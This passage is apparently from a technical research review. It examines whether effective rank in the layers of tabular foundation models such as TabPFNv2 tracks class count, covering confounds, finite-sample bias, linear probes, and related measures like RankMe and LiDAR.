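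Datasets with three to eight classes are about the same size as those with two, so the ten-class group accounts for much of the correlation between class count and dataset size. Across all 49 datasets, class count correlates with the number of columns at r = 0.60 and with the number of rows at r = 0.55. Without the eight datasets of digits, these correlations fall to 0.42 and 0.21.

Suppose effective rank depended on the number of columns and on nothing else related to class count. In a straight-line model, its correlation with class count would equal its correlation with the number of columns multiplied by 0.60, the correlation between the number of columns and class count. That product cannot exceed 0.60, so the number of columns could not fully explain a correlation of 0.64 unless sampling error accounted for the difference.

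Subject matter is a stronger candidate. A variable equal to 1 for digit datasets and 0 for the rest correlates with class count at 0.87. If digit datasets had high effective ranks for a reason other than class count, and class count made no further difference, a correlation of 0.74 between this variable and effective rank would produce the observed correlation of 0.64 between class count and effective rank.

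The number of columns may also affect effective rank. TabPFNv2 makes three versions of each column before processing the table, so a row of semeion enters the model as 768 values and a row of the banknote dataset as 12. More varied input could easily lead to more varied activations. In Konz and Mazurowski's image classifiers, the complexity of the images strongly predicted the peak in intrinsic dimension, even though every task had two classes. But a high effective rank does not require many columns. None of the ten regression datasets has more than 17 columns, yet their average effective rank at the last layer of TabPFNv2's regression version was 38.3.

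Class balance also varies with the number of classes. The largest class holds 68% of the rows in the average two-class dataset, but 29% in the average dataset with four or more classes. With a 93/7 split, as in one of the software-defect datasets, the gap between the two class means contributes about a quarter as much variance as it would with a 50/50 split. This imbalance could raise or lower effective rank, depending on how the rest of the variance is distributed.

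The datasets are also not independent. Six come from mfeat, and the same breast cancer data appears twice, once from scikit-learn and once from OpenML. Counting each source once leaves 43 datasets. If the correlation stayed at 0.64, its approximate 95% interval would widen only from 0.44–0.78 to 0.42–0.79. A bigger problem is that the eight digit datasets account for 63% of the variance in class count but come from only three sources. Six of the eight are the mfeat datasets, so anything unusual about those digits is counted six times.

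### Small samples lower the measured rank

The number of rows matters even if two datasets produce exactly the same kind of activations. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out the effect for the participation ratio:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

P is the number of inputs, and Q is the number of units sampled from a larger population, as when neuroscientists record some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial layer, so the Q term drops out.

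The P term arises because the usual calculation includes each input paired with itself. For centred data, the participation ratio is the square of the average squared length of the activations, divided by the average squared dot product between pairs of them. If the activations vary in many directions, those of two different inputs tend to be nearly at right angles, so their dot product is small, but an activation's dot product with itself is always large. These self-pairs make up 1/P of all pairs, so they inflate the denominator most when there are few inputs.

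If the true participation ratio is 50, the formula gives about 37.5 for a dataset of 150 rows and about 48.8 for one of 2,000. If the true value is 3, it gives 2.94 and 3.00, because 1/150 is tiny compared with 1/3. The formula assumes that the true value is large and that all rows have similar lengths, so the results for 3 are only rough. Even so, the number of rows can hardly affect a participation ratio as low as the 3.25 at TabPFNv2's last layer.

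Effective rank needs a separate check because it gives more weight to faint directions, which small samples measure poorly. For Gaussian data with k equally strong directions and more than k rows, random matrix theory gives

measured effective rank ≈ k × e^(−k/2n)

where n is the number of rows. With k = 50, the result is 42.3 for 150 rows and 49.4 for 2,000. For this flat spectrum, the bias is smaller than the participation ratio's.

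TabPFNv2's spectrum is far from flat, however. A spectrum in which one direction holds half the variance and 190 others share the rest equally has an effective rank of 27.6 and a participation ratio of 4.0, fairly close to the averages at the last layer (25.2 and 3.25). If the activation matrix contains only the query rows, a fifth of the dataset, extending the calculation to this spectrum gives an effective rank of about 10 for a dataset of 150 rows and about 24 for one of 2,000. The participation ratio stays close to 4 in both cases, so its stability is weak evidence that effective rank is unaffected by dataset size.

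Few of the datasets are that small. If every dataset had this spectrum, the measured effective rank would average about 19 for datasets with up to three classes and 22 for those with four or more. If the matrix also included the context rows, this gap would shrink from 3 to about 1. Biloš and colleagues observed a gap of 10.6 at the last layer, so under these assumptions the number of rows accounts for between a tenth and three tenths of it.

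Biloš and colleagues tested whether the number of context rows changed how two of the models turn their activations into predictions. They compared 1,000 rows with up to 1,500 on six datasets and found little difference. They did not repeat the rank measurements, and the range was narrow compared with the benchmark's 150 to 2,000 rows.

### Correcting the estimate

Chun and colleagues correct the participation ratio by leaving out every term in which the same row or unit appears twice. Centring introduces more such terms, because the mean subtracted from each row includes that row. The corrected calculation therefore averages over sets of up to four different rows, so it needs at least four rows. It estimates the numerator and denominator without bias, but dividing them reintroduces a small bias.

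On artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also applied it to the language model Llama 3, using the last-token activations from 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual participation ratio was much too low at every layer, but its pattern across layers was roughly right.

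That result is reassuring for depth profiles, which use the same inputs at every layer. It doesn't help when comparing datasets of different sizes, because the bias differs between them. The correction applies only to the participation ratio, so it can't be used directly on the effective ranks behind the 0.64.

Noise in the activations makes the participation ratio too high, whereas the small-sample bias makes it too low. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a small language model and computed participation ratios from a table with one row per token, where each row was the token's average activation over a sample of contexts. Averaging over a limited sample leaves some noise in every direction, which flattens the spectrum and so raises the ratio.

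To remove the noise, Oskin split the contexts into two halves, built a table from each, and calculated the covariance between the two tables instead of within one. Noise that is independent between the halves averages out, while the real differences between tokens appear in both. The correction changed the participation ratio by less than one in every copy of the model, even though the variance across contexts differed between copies by a factor of 700. Splitting the contexts doesn't fix the shortage of rows that Chun and colleagues address, because both halves contain the same tokens.

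One could apply the same method to a tabular model by giving it two different sets of context rows for the same queries. Variation that depended on the choice of context rows would then tend to cancel.

### Could the correlation be a chance result?

If class count had no effect, about one of the 24 correlations across the two models' layers would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The correlation of 0.64 at TabPFNv2's last layer is the highest of the 24, and the highest of many estimates tends to be somewhat too high.

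Biloš and colleagues correct for multiple testing, but the correction does not cover these correlations. They say it covers 30 headline results, although the itemised list adds up to 33. The correction uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With 24 tests and a 5% limit, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/24, the second with twice that, and so on. Every result up to the last one below its threshold passes.

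Under this method, 21 of the 24 published p-values remain significant. The exceptions are layers 0 and 3 of TabPFNv2 and layer 11 of TabICLv2. The negative correlation at TabPFNv2's layer 2 remains significant, although it was not significant under the simpler, stricter correction.

Testing many layers is therefore not a good explanation for the overall pattern. But the method doesn't correct the p-values themselves, which are too small because the datasets are related. A small p-value also doesn't identify the cause, which could be the number of classes, the number of columns or the use of digits as inputs.

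### When a few activations dominate the spectrum

Effective rank can also fall because a few activations become extremely large. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) uses these activations to explain two patterns in language models. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of what the text is about. A compression valley is a dip in the entropy of the spectrum in the middle layers.

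The paper proves that very large activations compress the representation and gives bounds on how much the entropy falls. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, both patterns appeared when the first token's activations became extremely large in the middle layers. Targeted ablations, which disable parts of a model, supported the theory.

A single row can have a large effect on the effective rank. For example, 1,000 tokens whose activations vary equally in 100 directions have an effective rank of 100. If the first token's activation becomes 100 times as long as the typical one, in a direction of its own, that token accounts for 91% of the total variance and the effective rank falls to about 2. Leaving out that token restores the original value.

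Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, so their matrix excluded the first token's activations. This may be why they found that dimensionality in Llama 3 rose towards the middle layers, where a compression valley would make it fall.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) also describes this effect in Evo, a model trained on DNA rather than text. At layer 11, the largest activations grew sharply and the spectrum became compressed. The paper recommends taking representations from layer 10, just before this happens.

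A failed training run can also lower the rank. Oskin's eight copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Training went badly in three of them, and their early layers had average participation ratios of 30 to 46, compared with 98 to 107 in the other five. The close agreement among those five suggests that dimensionality is fairly stable when training goes well. Biloš and colleagues measured only one set of classification weights for each of the two models, so retrained copies might give different correlations.

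Tables have no first token, but one row with a large enough activation would have the same effect. In TabPFNv2, a single direction holds much of the variance. That could be because a few rows have very large activations or because all the rows differ mainly along one line. Comparing the norms of the rows' hidden vectors would help distinguish the two.

Either way, a small change in the largest direction's share of the variance could produce the whole difference in effective rank between datasets with few classes and datasets with many. Suppose again that 190 other directions share the remaining variance equally. If the largest share is 55%, the effective rank is 21.1, the same as the average for datasets with up to three classes. If that share falls to 47% and the number of directions stays the same, the effective rank rises to 32.2, close to the average of 31.7 for datasets with four or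 more.

### Does the change with depth rule out other explanations?

One argument for the class-count explanation is that every layer processes the same datasets. Their rows, columns and subject matter are fixed, so differences between the inputs don't obviously explain why the correlation changes sign with depth in TabPFNv2 and fades in TabICLv2.

The differences between layers are good evidence against the sample-size explanation. Having fewer rows lowers the measured effective rank at every layer, and datasets with few classes tend to have fewer rows, so this bias always pushes the correlation upwards. It can't explain the negative correlation at TabPFNv2's layer 2, or why the gap in effective rank between datasets with few and many classes grows so quickly near TabPFNv2's output, from 2.2 at layer 8 to 6.0, 7.8 and 10.6 in the next three layers. The bias would be large enough to account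 for most of the gap at layer 8 if the matrix contained only query rows, but it would not grow nearly fivefold by layer 11.

The reply is much weaker against the number of columns. That number is fixed, but it could have opposite effects at different depths because layers can combine the columns differently. As a speculative example, an early layer might average over all the values in a row, which could smooth out more variation in a row of 768 values than in a row of 12. Effective rank would then be lower in datasets with many columns. Later layers could recover the differences and reverse the correlation.

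The fading correlation in TabICLv2 is what we would expect if varied columns raised effective rank at first and later layers discarded the variation that didn't help with prediction. But the labels added to the context rows at the start could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

TabPFNv2 gives the class-count explanation more support, because the gap grows over the layers where the model is completing its prediction. But those layers might be responding to something else about the digit datasets. Most of the datasets with many classes are digit datasets, so a change in how a layer processes digits would look much the same as a change in how it processes ten classes.

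## Does effective rank show whether a layer separates the classes?

A layer's effective rank can rise with the number of classes even if the layer does not separate those classes. Biloš and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of TabPFNv2, using the same 49 datasets they used to measure effective rank. The probes' accuracy did not track effective rank or its correlation with the number of classes.

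### Probe accuracy in TabPFNv2

| Layer | Effective rank | Correlation of rank with class count | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10.2 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 23.9 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 22.8 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 25.3 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 25.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

At layer 1, effective rank already correlates with class count at 0.50, but the probe's average accuracy is only 0.32, lower than the average of about 0.50 from always guessing the most common class. Layers 6 and 9 have nearly the same effective rank and correlation, yet the probe's accuracy is 0.46 at layer 6 and 0.78 at layer 9. At layer 11, the correlation peaks while the probe's accuracy falls.

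The jump between layers 8 and 9 does not depend on how the probe is tuned. Biloš and colleagues varied the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000, and the jump stayed between 0.29 and 0.32.

In the published averages, the correlation between effective rank and probe accuracy is −0.16 across all 12 layers and 0.71 without the first two. Because dropping two layers changes the correlation this much, it is a poor basis for choosing a layer.

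Separation can improve sharply without much change in effective rank. Suppose a two-class table has an effective rank of 16 at one layer, and the next layer adds a new direction that separates the classes perfectly. The formula for separate between-class and within-class directions gives an effective rank of 17.0 if the new direction holds 5% of the variance, and 12.8 if it holds 30%.

### What the probe can miss

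The scores far below 0.50 are odd, because a probe with no useful information should predict the most common class. This is probably because Biloš and colleagues trained the probe on context rows and tested it on query rows. If the activations came from the label cell, the probe could fit the context rows by using the label itself, which would fail on query rows, where that cell is blank. The probe might then predict the same arbitrary class for every query in a table, which would be right about 35% of the time on these datasets.

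An appendix instead describes testing on held-out context rows, but then reading the label should have given nearly perfect scores in the early layers.

If this explanation is right, the classes may be separated in the early layers despite the low scores. Class information is still present at layer 11 despite the drop there, since the model's own output head predicts from the query rows' activations at that layer with 85.4% accuracy. When Biloš and colleagues trained a new head with a hidden layer of the same width on context rows, it reached only 59.8% on 42 of the datasets. The probe therefore measures whether a boundary learned from labelled rows also works on unlabelled ones, which is a narrower question than whether the layer separates the classes.

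### How the models turn activations into predictions

At layer 9, TabPFNv2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote. Each query row assigns an attention weight to every context row, and the weights add up to 1. If three context rows have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and are labelled ill, healthy and ill, the vote is 0.7 for ill and 0.3 for healthy. The full rule averages this vote over the layer's six attention heads, which compute their weights separately.

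The vote alone is right 80.4% of the time, five points below the model. Its probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.89 on average, falling from 0.93 on two-class tables to 0.80 on ten-class tables. Biloš and colleagues attribute the difference to the feed-forward parts of layers 9 to 11.

The model depends on this attention pattern at layer 9. When every context row had the same weight there, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the level of always guessing the most common class. This is because a vote with equal weights always favours that class, whatever the query. Disabling the feed-forward part of any one layer lowered accuracy to a similar level, so the model does not depend on layer 9's attention alone.

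TabICLv2 behaves more like a nearest-class-mean rule, which averages the last-layer activations of the context rows in each class and assigns each query to the class with the nearest average. The rule scores 0.854 and the model scores 0.864, and they predict the same class for 92% of queries.

This rule's accuracy rises from 0.761 at layer 0 to 0.828 at layer 7 and 0.854 at layer 11. Effective rank rises over the first part of that range and falls over the second, but the class means become more useful in both parts. The rule is most accurate at the last layer, where effective rank has its weakest correlation with class count (0.21).

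Neither rule works on the other model. The nearest-class-mean rule scores 0.523 on TabPFNv2's last layer, and the vote scores 0.470 on TabICLv2. The nearest-class-mean result has the same weakness as the probe, because the class means come from labelled rows.

### Is low rank a bottleneck?

Biloš and colleagues argue that low rank need not be a bottleneck for TabPFNv2, because its readout relies on attention. This is plausible, but attention still depends on the geometry of the activations. Layer 9 computes its attention from layer 8's activations. In the median dataset, distances between layer 8's activations account for 49% of the variation in layer 9's attention weights, compared with 17% for distances in the original table. The geometry of layer 8 therefore seems to matter, even though the layer's effective rank is only 16.

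A few directions can be enough for a query to find the right context rows. Suppose 100 context rows sit at equal distances around a circle, with labels alternating between A and B. The effective rank is 2, and a linear probe would do little better than chance. But a query close to one of the rows can give that row nearly all its attention and copy its label, so the attention-weighted vote works well. The same two directions would also be enough if each row had its own class, for 100 classes in total.

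A nearest-class-mean rule can also work with very few directions, as in the earlier example of ten class means on a line. Low rank becomes a bottleneck when the missing directions would have carried distinctions that the readout needs. One could test for this by removing directions and measuring how much accuracy drops, as Yang and colleagues did with a language model. Biloš and colleagues didn't run this test on their tabular models.

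### The case for RankMe

Effective rank has been more reliable for detecting collapsed representations. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) studied 110 image networks trained by five self-supervised methods with different learning rates, loss weights and other settings. They computed the effective rank of each network's representations on 25,600 images. Among networks trained by the same method, those with higher effective rank generally had better probe accuracy, both on ImageNet and on datasets not used in training.

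They then used RankMe to choose settings without labels. For each setting, they kept the run with the highest RankMe and compared it with the run that had the best accuracy on labelled ImageNet images. On average, the run chosen with RankMe was less than half a percentage point less accurate. In one comparison of learning rates, the run with the highest RankMe was also the most accurate, at 59.7%, while choosing by a rival measure based on how fast the spectrum decays gave a run that scored 36.2%.

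Garrido and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from a table of correct answers, with a row for each input, a column for each class and a 1 marking the right class. A linear classifier multiplies the activation matrix by weights and adds a constant to each column, so the rank of its output can exceed that of the activations by at most one. If the activations' rank is too low, no linear classifier can reproduce the table exactly. With 1,000 inputs split equally among ten classes, the smallest possible squared error grows by 100 for each rank the output falls short of ten. They conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank, then levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

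This argument is weaker than it seems, because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, which can take far fewer directions than reproducing the table. The argument is also about ordinary rank, not effective rank.

The levelling off matters for tasks with few classes. Garrido and colleagues discuss it for Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs with fewer classes than ImageNet. Among the networks trained with VICReg, the one with the highest rank did not perform best on this dataset. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They also advise comparing only runs of the same training method, since other things besides rank affect accuracy.

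By the same argument, a higher rank would help TabPFNv2 little on these tables. None of them has more than ten classes, and the effective rank at the last layer already averages 25 and would be higher if measured with RankMe.

### Comparing 260 image models

Arputharaj and colleagues tested RankMe on a much more varied set of 260 pretrained image models. They computed it at each model's last layer, fitted a linear classifier to the same activations, and compared the models' ranking by RankMe with their ranking by the classifier's test accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The "÷ width" columns use RankMe divided by the number of units.

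| Dataset | All | All, ÷ width | Self-supervised | Self-supervised, ÷ width | Supervised | Supervised, ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.46 | −0.19 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
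| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.59 |

Across all models, RankMe correlates weakly to moderately with accuracy. Dividing RankMe by width reverses the correlation on EuroSAT and removes it on the other five datasets. For self-supervised models, however, the correlation is clearly positive on three of the six datasets after this division. Because there are only 32 self-supervised models, correlations below about 0.35 in that group are not statistically significant.

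RankMe looks much better within a single family of architectures. Arputharaj and colleagues calculated 24 correlations, one for each of four families on each of six datasets, and 23 were significantly positive, ranging from 0.36 to 0.94. When they divided RankMe by width, only one correlation was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. For the RegNet family on Flowers-102, the correlation fell from 0.70 to −0.82.

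Model size probably explains much of this, since larger models in a family tend to be both wider and more accurate, and RankMe rises with width. The negative correlations are also hard to interpret, because dividing by width can overcorrect. Still, the comparison shows that RankMe's success within a family is not good evidence that an evenly spread spectrum separates classes better.

EuroSAT has only ten classes, but its correlation of 0.42 is the second highest of the six datasets. This also fits poorly with the idea that rank stops mattering once it exceeds the number of classes, unless width explains the correlation.

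RankMe's correlation with accuracy also depends on the classifier. When Arputharaj and colleagues gave each test image the label of its nearest training image, the correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.56. Intrinsic dimension correlated with accuracy more consistently than RankMe did under both classifiers. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate on all six datasets, although the correlation ranged from −0.18 to −0.76 with the linear classifier.

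### Comparing layers of language models

Layers within one language model usually have the same width, so differences in width don't confound comparisons between them. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) compared effective rank with probe performance across the layers of five language models. Its main subject was the conceptor, a filter that keeps high-variance directions almost unchanged and weakens the others.

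They computed effective rank from plain singular values, using 200 sentences for each of three concepts. The sentences came in contrasting pairs, such as positive and negative opinions. They trained the probes on six public datasets about related subjects, which gave 30 depth profiles. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

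The mean correlation between effective rank and AUC was −0.451, so probes tended to perform better on layers with lower effective rank. But both quantities change with depth, and that alone can make them correlate. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve against depth to each quantity and correlated the residuals. The mean correlation shrank to −0.046. Positive correlations in some profiles could still be cancelling negative ones in others, but effective rank gives no general rule for how well a layer separates the classes.

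Choosing the layer with the highest effective rank gave an AUC that was on average 6.2 percentage points lower than using the middle layer. The conceptor's average strength, which also depends on the overall size of the activations, still had a correlation of 0.205 after the same adjustment for depth, but the layer with the highest value was 1.7 points worse than the middle layer.

### Reinforcement learning

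Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards, offers an earlier example of the risk of generalising from a narrow comparison. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in many Atari games, agents trained on recorded play did worse when the rank of their last hidden layer collapsed. This association alone does not show that the collapse caused the poor play.

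In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested this on Atari and two other sets of tasks. They define effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total. For the earlier spectrum with 101 directions, this definition gives 100, while the entropy formula gives 12.4.

Among Atari agents trained with one algorithm and mainly different learning rates, those with higher effective rank tended to score better. When the comparison included other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes, such as a different activation function or an additional training objective, could raise the rank without improving the agent's performance.

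Depending on the stage of training, a low rank could also occur in an agent that was about to improve or in one that was getting worse. Rank fell to a minimum early on, while the agents were learning simple behaviours, and they then learned more complex ones. Later, the networks could lose some of their capacity to represent the task, and performance sometimes suffered.

### High rank as richness or as noise

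Researchers disagree about whether a high rank indicates useful features. Garrido and colleagues think it does, and Biloš and colleagues similarly interpret TabPFNv2's higher rank on tables with many classes. Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that extra directions raise RankMe whether they carry useful variance or noise. Earlier papers also disagreed about low rank. Kumar and colleagues linked it to poor performance, while Huh and colleagues argued in 2021 that it helps image classifiers.

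High rank is a reasonable sign of a rich representation when collapse is a real danger and the networks differ little in other ways, such as when someone is choosing a learning rate for one self-supervised method with the same architecture and images. It is also a more reasonable sign when the final task is unknown or has very many classes. For example, iNaturalist, one of the datasets Garrido and colleagues used, has 8,142 classes of plants and animals, far more than the 2,048 units in the layer they tested.

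It is more reasonable to read extra rank as noise when the rank is already far above what separating the classes requires, as in TabPFNv2's last layer on tables with two or three classes. Another reason to suspect noise is that an untrained network has a similar rank, as did the ResNet-18 with random weights that Whittaker and colleagues tested. The strongest evidence is that removing directions raises accuracy, which Yang and colleagues saw in some layers of a language model.

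Whether variation counts as noise depends on the task. The slant of someone's handwriting is noise for a network that recognises digits, but useful for one that identifies the writer. A general-purpose image model may need to keep information about both the digit and the slant. TabPFNv2's last layer has less need to keep extra information, because it feeds only the output head that predicts the current table's labels. Much of its effective rank of 25 could come from variation that never affects a prediction, but effective rank is calculated without the labels or the output head, so it cannot show how much.

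## How can class-dependent geometry be measured directly?

Researchers can use the class labels they already have to split each layer's variance into between-class and within-class parts. At TabPFNv2's last layer, this split would help show whether tables with many classes have a higher effective rank because they have more class means or because their rows are more varied. The between-class share of the variance should be about a quarter in the first case and much smaller in the second.

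### Measuring one layer

1. Choose the inputs. Take the same number from every dataset, divided equally between its classes. In a tabular model, use only query rows, because a context row's activations may contain its label.
2. Run the model and store the activations at each layer. Subtract each unit's mean, then compute the layer's overall effective rank.
3. Average the activations of each class, and compute the between-class and within-class covariance matrices. The between-class share, b, is the total variance in the first matrix divided by the total variance in both.
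4. Compute the effective rank of each matrix. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are already variances, so divide them by their sum without squaring them.
5. Train a linear probe on some of the inputs and test it on the rest. In a tabular model, both sets should again be query rows.
6. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 3 to 5.

The first step is awkward for the benchmark Biloš and colleagues used, because its smallest tables have only 30 query rows. One could repeatedly draw 30 rows from each larger table and average the results, or drop the smallest tables and use more rows from the others.

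The numbers from steps 2 to 4 also show whether between-class and within-class variation share directions. With ten classes, b = 0.5, and effective ranks of 9 between classes and 30 within them, the overall effective rank is 32.9 if the directions are separate and 23.1 if the class means differ along nine of the 30 within-class directions. An overall value well below the one for separate directions therefore means that inputs of the same class also vary along the directions that distinguish the classes.

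### The chance baseline

Class means calculated from a finite sample differ a little even when the labels mean nothing. If we assign the labels to n rows at random, the expected between-class share is

(C − 1) / (n − 1)

After centring, a unit's activations on n examples can vary in n − 1 independent ways, and differences between C class means account for C − 1 of these. Random labels have no systematic alignment with any of them, so differences between the class means account for (C − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. This holds for any spectrum, layer width and class sizes.

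| Rows | 2 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.4% | 13.8% | 31.0% |
| 150 | 0.67% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.45% |

The baseline rises with class count, so the raw between-class share would correlate with class count even in a layer that contained no class information. The statistic epsilon squared corrects for this by subtracting the baseline from the observed share and dividing by one minus the baseline. With ten classes, an observed share of 15% becomes 9.5% for 150 rows and 14.6% for 2,000.

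The corrected share can be negative, and anyone averaging it over many small tables should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero biases the average upward. Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, simulated four groups with 20 observations and a true share of 1%. More than half of the corrected estimates were negative, and replacing them with zero raised the average estimate to almost 6%.

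Shuffling the labels between rows, with the activations unchanged, gives the same baseline without the formula. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times also shows how much the share varies by chance. If only three shuffles give a share at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.004.

Researchers in other fields use this kind of test to compare groups of microbes or stone tools. *The Power of Microbiome Studies* points out that the test assumes a similar spread within each group. *Exploring the utility of unretouched lithic flakes as markers of cultural change* randomly reduces the larger group to the size of the smaller one, because the test can be unreliable when the groups differ in both size and spread. This is another reason to balance the classes in step 1.

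Shuffling is even more useful for the effective rank of the between-class part, which has no such simple baseline. With two classes, this rank is always 1. With ten equal classes and within-class variance spread evenly over 30 directions, shuffled labels give about 7.7, close to the maximum of 9. The between-class effective rank can therefore rise with class count even when the layer does not represent the classes, so it has to be compared with the shuffled value and read alongside the between-class share.

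### Effective dimension within a class

*Using Effective Dimension to Analyze Feature Transformations in Deep Neural Networks* (Ravichandran, Jain and Rakhlin, 2019) measured the spread of individual classes by applying the singular value decomposition to one class of images at a time. Across datasets and architectures, the effective dimension of a class rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and the rate of the fall was related to how well the network performed in training. Differences between class means cannot have caused this pattern, because each measurement used only one class.

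*Parseval Networks* (2017), a paper on making image classifiers more robust to small malicious changes, compared the dimension of the data in each class with the dimension of all the data. In layers 3 and 4 of its own networks, all classes together occupied about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions, while a single class occupied about 30% and 19%. In an ordinary network trained with weight decay and altered copies of the images, both figures were about 0.4%.

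The gap in the Parseval networks suggests that different classes occupy partly different directions. But the lack of a gap in the ordinary network doesn't mean its classes overlap, because well-separated classes can share directions.

*The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* (2017) measured dimension in a still smaller region, around a single image. It added random noise to pictures of a Persian cat, a container ship and a volcano, and counted the directions in which each picture's noisy copies varied inside the image classifier VGG19. The count was similar for all three and fell quickly with depth. This method doesn't need labels, but it measures how the network's representations vary under noise, which may differ from how they vary across real images of cats.

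A large gap between the effective rank of a typical class and that of the pooled within-class covariance means that the classes vary along different directions, so both are worth computing. Comparing the effective ranks of single classes requires the same number of rows per class. If 400 query rows are split evenly, a class has 200 rows when there are two classes but only 40 when there are ten, which limits its effective rank to 39.

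### LiDAR

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) combined the two parts into one number, LiDAR ("linear discriminant analysis rank"), for self-supervised image models. They objected to RankMe because a linear layer can give activations almost any spectrum without adding information. Some training methods also encourage a spread-out spectrum to prevent collapse, so a high rank may not reflect anything meaningful about the images.

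LiDAR treats every image as its own class. The members of the class are altered copies of the image, made with the same crops, colour changes or masks that the model saw in training. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the between-class covariance of the image averages and the within-class covariance of the copies, adding a small constant to every variance in the second.
2. Rescale the space so that the copies vary equally in every direction. In symbols, the result is Σ_within^(−1/2) Σ_between Σ_within^(−1/2), the discriminant matrix.
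3. Take the effective rank of this matrix, using its eigenvalues as the variances.

The rescaling can change the effective rank considerably. For example, suppose the class means and the copies both have variances of 9 and 1 along the same two directions. The between-class effective rank is 1.4. After rescaling, the class means have a variance of 1 in both directions and LiDAR is 2, because the differences between images are equally large relative to the variation among copies. Stretching a unit changes ordinary effective rank but not LiDAR, apart from the effect of the small constant.

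Thilak and colleagues trained networks with many settings and compared each measure with linear probe accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the proportion they rank in opposite orders. For methods that train two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, the last two columns use the student.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
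|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid of settings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, end of training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR has the highest value in four of the five rows. Part of its advantage over RankMe comes from using altered images, as the middle column shows. For I-JEPA with random settings, RankMe on altered images agreed with accuracy better than LiDAR did overall, but LiDAR was better for picking a good network. Picking by LiDAR gave an accuracy of 61.2% with the student and 66.9% with the teacher, compared with 53.4% for either version of RankMe and 69.0% for the best network available.

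Thilak and colleagues found that LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy when computed on VICReg's high-dimensional projector outputs, so the result in the table uses the layer before the projector. They also warn that comparing training methods with LiDAR is difficult, because each method makes its altered copies differently. *IConE* makes such a comparison, and its method scores far higher than the alternatives. But that method trains the network to pull copies of an image together while keeping the targets for different images apart, which is close to directly rewarding a high LiDAR.

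LiDAR needs no class labels, but it needs several views (altered copies) of each input. Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 views each for I-JEPA, and 10,000 images with ten views each for VICReg. The number of images limits the LiDAR value, just as the number of classes limits the rank of the between-class covariance. Tabular models have no standard way to create views, though one could process the same query row with several different samples of context rows.

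When real labels, rather than individual images, define the classes, the discriminant matrix has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Its effective rank measures how evenly the class differences are spread, but not how large they are. In a layer with 192 units, shuffling the labels of ten classes would typically give an effective rank close to 9, because random differences are spread fairly evenly after the space is rescaled. The sum of the eigenvalues, compared with its value under shuffled labels, is a better sign of whether the classes differ at all.

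### Changing the labels of one table

None of these measurements can separate the effect of class count from the effects of other differences between datasets. An experiment could do so by changing the labels of a single table. The experiment described below is a proposal, not a published result.

The mfeat tables of handwritten digits suit this well, since each has 200 rows for every digit. The experimenter would run a tabular model three times on one of these tables, with the same rows, columns and split into context and query rows:

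- with the ten original labels;
- with five labels, each covering two digits;
- with two labels, each covering five digits.

A tabular foundation model receives the labels as part of its input, so its weights stay the same and the query activations from the three runs are directly comparable. An image classifier would need retraining for each set of labels.

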